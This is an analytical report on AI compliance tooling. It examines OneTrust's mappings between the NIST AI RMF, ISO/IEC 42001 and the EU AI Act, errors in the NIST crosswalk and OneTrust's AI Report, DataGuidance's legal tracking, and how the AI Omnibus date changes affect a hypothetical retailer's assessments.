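A crosswalk matches the provisions of one framework with those of another. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's website lists related ISO provisions beside each NIST subcategory. For GOVERN 1.3, it lists clauses 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment).

Suppose the retailer adopts a rule that tools ranking people go to a committee, while tools sorting invoices get a short review. If the rule reflects the retailer's risk tolerance, it meets most of GOVERN 1.3 but much less of the ISO clauses. The retailer would still need a consistent method for assessing risks, a plan for treating them and a statement of applicability. The ISO clauses listed in the crosswalk are relevant, but meeting GOVERN 1.3 is not enough to meet them.

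Microsoft supplied this table, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. NIST staff check submissions before posting them, but NIST warns that a listing does not imply either document fully covers the other. Its listing rules also require the other document to be free to use online, but ISO sells its standard, so readers need a paid copy to check half of the table.

They have good reason to check, because the table is based on the standard's final draft, not the published edition, and contains some errors. It gives B.3.2 the title "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. GOVERN 5.2 appears twice, with different ISO provisions. A vendor that imported the table into its software without checking it would import these errors too. OneTrust's workflow page does not identify which crosswalk, if any, its mappings are based on.

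Some of the table's matches are weak even where the reference numbers are correct. The table matches MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, with ISO guidance on assessing a system's impact on individuals and society. The retailer could carefully assess how a biased ranking would harm older applicants without measuring whether the ranking is biased.

One way to find such problems is to check each link from both ends. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, did this for fourteen legal instruments surrounding the EU AI Act. Fabiano specified the kind of relationship behind each link and the conditions on it, then reconstructed the link from the other instrument's side. The checks exposed only six wrong article references and three inaccurate legal descriptions, but a specialist had compiled the collection by hand.

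The same check is useful for the NIST and ISO table, which links MEASURE 1.3, on using assessors who did not build the system, to ISO clause 9.2.2, on the internal audit programme. An internal audit could help a company meet MEASURE 1.3, because internal auditors could be among those assessors. Meeting MEASURE 1.3 does much less to satisfy clause 9.2.2, because an expert who reviews the CV tool's risk measurements has not audited the retailer's whole management system. A mapping that recorded only "related" would not show this difference, so a customer should look for labels such as "supports", "partly meets" and "meets".

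### Human oversight under three frameworks

OneTrust gives human oversight as an example of a reusable control. For the retailer, the control might be that a trained recruiter can overrule the tool's ranking. The retailer could test it every quarter by giving recruiters 20 ranked CVs, including five the tool clearly misjudged, and counting how many of the five they correct.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor, as the provider, to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the tool. Article 26 separately requires the retailer to assign competent people to oversee it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in a commentary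 on Mondaq, oversight is a requirement for systems already in that class.

Under MAP 3.5 in the NIST framework, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight in line with its Govern policies. The crosswalk links this to ISO guidance on responsible design (B.6.1.3), technical documentation (B.6.2.7) and information for users (B.8.2), which suits the vendor better than the retailer. The retailer would find more useful matches under GOVERN 3.2, on roles in overseeing AI. The crosswalk links that entry to competence (clause 7.2) and objectives for responsible use (B.9.3). Software that followed only the MAP 3.5 links would direct the retailer to design controls, even though the vendor designed the tool.

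| Provision | What the recruiters' test supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (vendor) | Some sign that users can spot and correct errors | Oversight functions designed into the tool before release; technical documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (retailer) | Competence of the overseers | Their formal assignment, authority and support |
| NIST MAP 3.5 | Assessment of the oversight process | A written process that follows the retailer's policy |
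| ISO clause 7.2 and B.9.3 | Competence of the overseers | Objectives for responsible use; the statement of applicability; internal audit |

The same test, training records and written oversight procedure can be used for all four rows, but no single pass mark applies to all of them. If the recruiters correct three of the five errors, the retailer could decide that this is enough under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, where it largely sets its own criteria. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that effective oversight is possible, and a regulator who saw the same score might conclude that the interface hides too much. If a platform stored only "passed", users couldn't see this difference, so it would be better to store the score and judge it separately for each provision.

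### Why an ISO certificate gives no presumption of conformity

Under EU product law, a company that follows certain standards gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. Under the Act, only harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal have this effect, according to the European Parliament briefing. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so a certified company still has to prove compliance in the ordinary way, though the certificate may persuade a customer or help answer a regulator's questions.

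The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote a new standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers, although they could have adopted an international standard unchanged. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is centred on the organisation, while the European draft is built around the conformity of each AI system. The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements.

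Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an organisation plans how it will tell users about incidents. Under the European draft, a provider also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities within the Act's deadlines. CMS give these as two days for critical infrastructure, ten after a death and fifteen in other cases. The draft also requires providers to turn legal requirements into testable system requirements and to finish validation before release.

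CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made it applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The Parliament's briefing confirms that the standard was published in the Official Journal that month. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the AI Omnibus gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

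It is uncertain whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. In its June 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. CMS, however, expected it to follow Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to Article 17. A provider that intends to rely on the presumption should have a lawyer compare the published annex with Article 40 of the Act, which establishes the presumption.

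CMS places human oversight in prEN 18229-1 rather than EN 18286, and lists separate draft standards for risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity and logging. All of these drafts were still in development in October 2026, so the vendor of the CV tool had no cited standard to follow for Article 14.

There is a good argument for not making too much of these differences, since both standards involve policies, assigned roles, competent staff, control of suppliers and regular reviews. The European draft has an annex matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider can add the new requirements to its existing management system. CMS conclude that most organisations can "adapt rather than rebuild". This seems right about the workload, and it is the best argument for a shared control library like OneTrust's. A vendor with an ISO certificate could probably reuse its training records, document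 controls and supplier reviews, then concentrate on incident reporting, post-market monitoring and the technical file. The retailer may not need EN 18286, because Article 17 applies to providers. ISO/IEC 42001 could well be more useful to a company that only buys AI tools.

OneTrust's workflow page mentions Article 17 and ISO/IEC 42001 but not EN 18286. The templates that customers see may cover EN 18286, so a provider considering the product should ask OneTrust for the mapping and check whether it is based on the 2025 draft or the 2026 standard.

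## DataGuidance: tracking AI laws worldwide

A mapping can become outdated when the law or standard behind it changes. To detect these changes, OneTrust uses DataGuidance, its legal research service, which tracks privacy, security and AI law worldwide.

### History and contributors

Lindsey Greig founded DataGuidance as a privacy research business. OneTrust (2019) announced on 11 March 2019 that it had bought the company. The sellers' adviser, Quercus, lists the price as "not disclosed". Bracy reported in *OneTrust acquires DataGuidance* that OneTrust's chief executive, Kabir Barday, said customers now wanted a compliance programme that would still work as new laws kept coming, instead of one built around a single law.

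At the time of the sale, DataGuidance had more than 15 in-house researchers and a network of 500 outside lawyers. Its content and network have since grown more than its geographic coverage. In October 2024, OneTrust (2024) reported 1,700 outside legal professionals and more than 25,000 articles and notes, but still just over 300 jurisdictions, about the same as in 2019. (The same press release lists 2,000 "external expert partners" without explaining how they differ from the legal professionals.) The current product page, OneTrust's *Stay Ahead of Global Privacy Regulations*, repeats the figures for contributors and articles. The jurisdiction count must include states and provinces, since there are fewer than 300 countries, and a sample chart on the page compares Alberta with Algeria and Angola.

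Outside lawyers write much of the material. OneTrust's *Contributor Community*, a 2024 data sheet for law firms, describes two main formats. A guidance note, written from a detailed OneTrust template, explains the requirements on one topic in one jurisdiction. An insight is an article about a trend or new development. The in-house legal research team supports the lawyers and checks each text against the house style before publication. Lawyers pay nothing to take part, and OneTrust promotes them with a profile, a directory entry and a link to their firm's website.

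This is a sensible way to cover 300 jurisdictions. A local lawyer knows how the authorities apply a law, and a common template makes the notes easier to compare. The notes get a style check, but the data sheet doesn't mention a second lawyer who checks the substance or a schedule for revising old notes. A law firm has good reason to make a note accurate when it is published under the firm's name, but less reason to update it when the law changes two years later. Keeping the notes current therefore depends largely on the in-house analysts, and OneTrust doesn't say how many it now has.

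### Tools, and the place of AI law

Subscribers can set up email alerts for chosen jurisdictions and topics, export reports and compare laws side by side. Each tracker collects developments on one subject, such as enforcement decisions, US laws or AI.

The service is still mainly about privacy. OneTrust sells it as part of its Privacy Automation product, and the comparisons it advertised in 2024 covered retention periods, people's rights over their data, data transfers, cookies and data residency. AI had a tracker but was not among those comparisons, although the current product page lists AI among the subjects of its charts and trackers. OneTrust's *Defining a New Direction for Data* reports 3,209 regulatory updates in a year and 134 developments in AI laws and standards in 2024. If the AI developments are part of the same count, they make up about 4% of it. This is partly because there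 are far more privacy laws than AI laws, but a customer who wants the service for AI should check the AI notes for its own countries before relying on the overall figures.

The October 2024 redesign also added OneTrust Copilot, an AI assistant that answers legal questions and summarises news from the library. In the announcement and on the product page, OneTrust gives no accuracy figures and does not explain how Copilot chooses between an old note and a newer one that contradicts it. A customer could test this during a demonstration by asking when the EU's duties for CV-screening tools begin, because the correct answer changed in July 2026 and the library probably holds texts from before and after the change.

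### The 2025 AI Report

Most DataGuidance content is for subscribers, but OneTrust's *AI Report* (2025) is a substantial public sample. Maryam Abass, a DataGuidance analyst, presented the report's findings in OneTrust's webinar *The Global AI Regulatory Landscape*, dated 21 October 2025.

The report covers 16 enacted laws, 11 drafts and 13 frameworks. OneTrust prioritized instruments that are formally adopted, impose binding duties, address central risks such as discrimination, define who is responsible for what, and have influence abroad. It included drafts and voluntary frameworks where they seemed likely to shape later rules. Seven of the enacted laws are American, seven are Asian, and the other two are the EU AI Act and a Greek law. Brazil is represented only by two bills, and the report has no entries for Canada or any African country. OneTrust describes the selection as "non-exhaustive"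 and tells readers to consult their own lawyer because the report is not legal advice.

The entry on the EU AI Act has a serious mistake. OneTrust wrote that the duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2027, but at the time that date was correct only for AI in regulated products. The duties for most Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due a year earlier. *The EU AI Act's New Timeline Gives Organizations More Time* (Kateifides, 2026), by OneTrust's own regulatory specialist, gives August 2026 as the old Annex III date. In late 2025, the retailer with the CV-screening tool could have relied on the report and planned for a deadline twelve months too late. It would have avoided the consequences only because the AI Omnibus has since postponed those duties.

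The report also sorts AI systems into three risk classes, where other OneTrust pages have four. The difference in number matters little, because the Act has no official list of four levels, but the conflicting labels could mislead readers. In the report, "minimal-risk" systems have transparency duties and "low-risk" systems have no additional ones. In OneTrust's August 2026 guide to the Act, transparency duties apply to "limited risk" systems, while providers of "minimal risk" systems are only encouraged to adopt a code of conduct. A company that recorded its chatbot as "minimal" after reading the report could later conclude from the guide that it did not have to notify users.

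OneTrust also makes smaller errors outside the EU entry. It lists the Council of Europe's AI convention among "non-binding instruments" while correctly describing it as a legally binding treaty. It also says the convention has taken effect after saying that nobody has ratified it, but the convention needs five ratifications to take effect. OneTrust calls the NIST framework voluntary, then describes the framework's "obligations" and its "prescriptive approach" to documentation. A team that built a template from that passage might treat NIST's suggestions as legal duties.

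Most of the entries are useful summaries, and errors are hard to avoid in a text that covers 40 instruments. But the wrong date was for the best-known AI law in the world, and a reader could have caught the error by checking Article 113 of the Act. In August 2026, OneTrust still offered the *AI Report* for download on a page with no edition date.

### A comparison with the IAPP's tracker

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, publishes a narrower alternative, the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*. Updated in January 2026, it covers 29 jurisdictions, including Canada, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria. For each, it lists AI laws and policies, the responsible authorities, related laws and wider developments, with links to many of the original documents. The web version, by Simpson, Denney and colleagues, is for members, but the January edition is also available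 as a PDF. The IAPP warns that the tracker does not include every initiative.

DataGuidance covers more than ten times as many jurisdictions as the IAPP's tracker across all its subjects, and it also offers alerts and longer explanations. OneTrust does not publish how many of those jurisdictions have AI coverage, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two services on AI law. The IAPP's tracker is better for finding an official text quickly, which is what a reader of the *AI Report* would have needed. It is less useful for following weekly changes, because the January edition predates the final Omnibus by six months. The two organisations also have a commercial tie, since OneTrust co-sponsored a series of articles on AI law published by the IAPP (2024).

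### The AI Omnibus, from webinar to guide

The Omnibus is a good test of how OneTrust handles a change in the law, because it moved dates customers had already planned around. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. On 25 June 2026, DataGuidance held a webinar titled *The EU AI Act May Be Delayed. Your AI Risk Isn't* (OneTrust, 2026). An in-house analyst and three lawyers from Fieldfisher and Dittmar & Indrenius were to discuss the likely timetable and which duties companies should still prioritise. The final vote was still to come, so the title correctly treated the delay as a possibility.

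In a post on 8 July, after the Council's final approval but before the changes were published, Kateifides correctly gave the old and new dates for both kinds of high-risk system. The post also gave 2 December 2026 as the deadline for providers to have transparency measures in place for AI-generated content, but that date applies only to generators already on the market. A company launching a new generator in September had to comply from the first day.

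Kateifides also wrote that the underlying requirements "remain unchanged". This slightly overstates the case, because the changes for safety components and machinery did alter some companies' duties. It is still good advice for a company tempted to stop preparing, though it also serves the interests of a company that sells compliance software.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case. On 10 August, OneTrust published a longer guide, Kateifides (2026), *Navigating the Next Phase of the EU AI Act*. The new material at the top is mostly accurate. It gives the dates, mentions the new bans, and explains that the transparency duties generally start in August but apply later to certain generated content.

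Later passages in the guide come from a much older version. In one, the Act "is still in a draft stage"; in another, it is approaching final approval. Most readers will recognise these as outdated, but the error in the guide's account of the data requirements is harder to spot. According to the guide, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which was the wording of the Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers can meet the adopted requirement but not the one in the guide, because nobody has error-free data on a large scale.

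OneTrust therefore reported the news quickly and got the main dates right, but added the update to an old text without checking the rest. The notes that subscribers see may be better maintained. The download page for the company's e-book, *The Complete Guide to the EU AI Act*, lists the new milestones.

### From a legal change to a customer's template

OneTrust has advertised a close connection between its research and software since 2019, when it announced that DataGuidance guidance was "integrated directly into OneTrust products". Its *Regulatory intelligence* describes tracking regulatory changes, matching them to the business units they affect, and feeding the results into compliance workflows. It does not say which team rewrites a template's questions after a change, or how long the update usually takes.

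OneTrust's developer page *Launch Assessment* describes two ways for a program to identify the template when it starts an assessment. One always selects the latest published version, an option OneTrust added in January 2021 (OneTrust, 2021). The other may keep sending staff an old questionnaire, so customers whose own software starts assessments have reason to check which identifier it uses. According to OneTrust, customers can also export templates and import them into another OneTrust account. This is useful for a group of companies, but OneTrust does not explain whether its later corrections reach copies that a customer has moved or edited.

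The public documentation also doesn't cover what happens to assessments that staff have already started or finished when a template changes. ServiceNow's *Create a template version* (2026) explains that in its competing product, existing assessments keep the version they started with and only new ones use the new version. OneTrust may well work the same way. If it does, publishing a corrected template won't affect systems a company has already approved, and someone has to decide which of them to assess again.

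The Omnibus shows why that decision needs a person. Suppose the retailer assessed its CV-screening tool and an image generator for its marketing team in 2025:

| Change in the law | Effect on the 2025 records | Work for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027 | The deadline is wrong, but the answers still hold | Correct the date |
| The cut-off for exempting older systems moves to the same day | The form may never have asked when the vendor first sold the CV tool | Add the question and ask the vendor |
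| New bans on certain sexual imagery apply from 2 December 2026 | The assessment of the image generator has no questions about them | Reassess the generator |

DataGuidance can alert the retailer that the law has changed, but somebody then has to read the amendment, work out which answers it affects and search the inventory for the systems with those answers. This lets the staff reopen only the affected assessments, including the image generator's, without wasting time on the rest.

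Before signing a contract, a customer can ask OneTrust to fill the gaps in its documentation. The most revealing request would be for the change history of the EU AI Act template, including when OneTrust revised it after 24 July 2026, which questions it changed, who approved the changes, and how existing customers found out.
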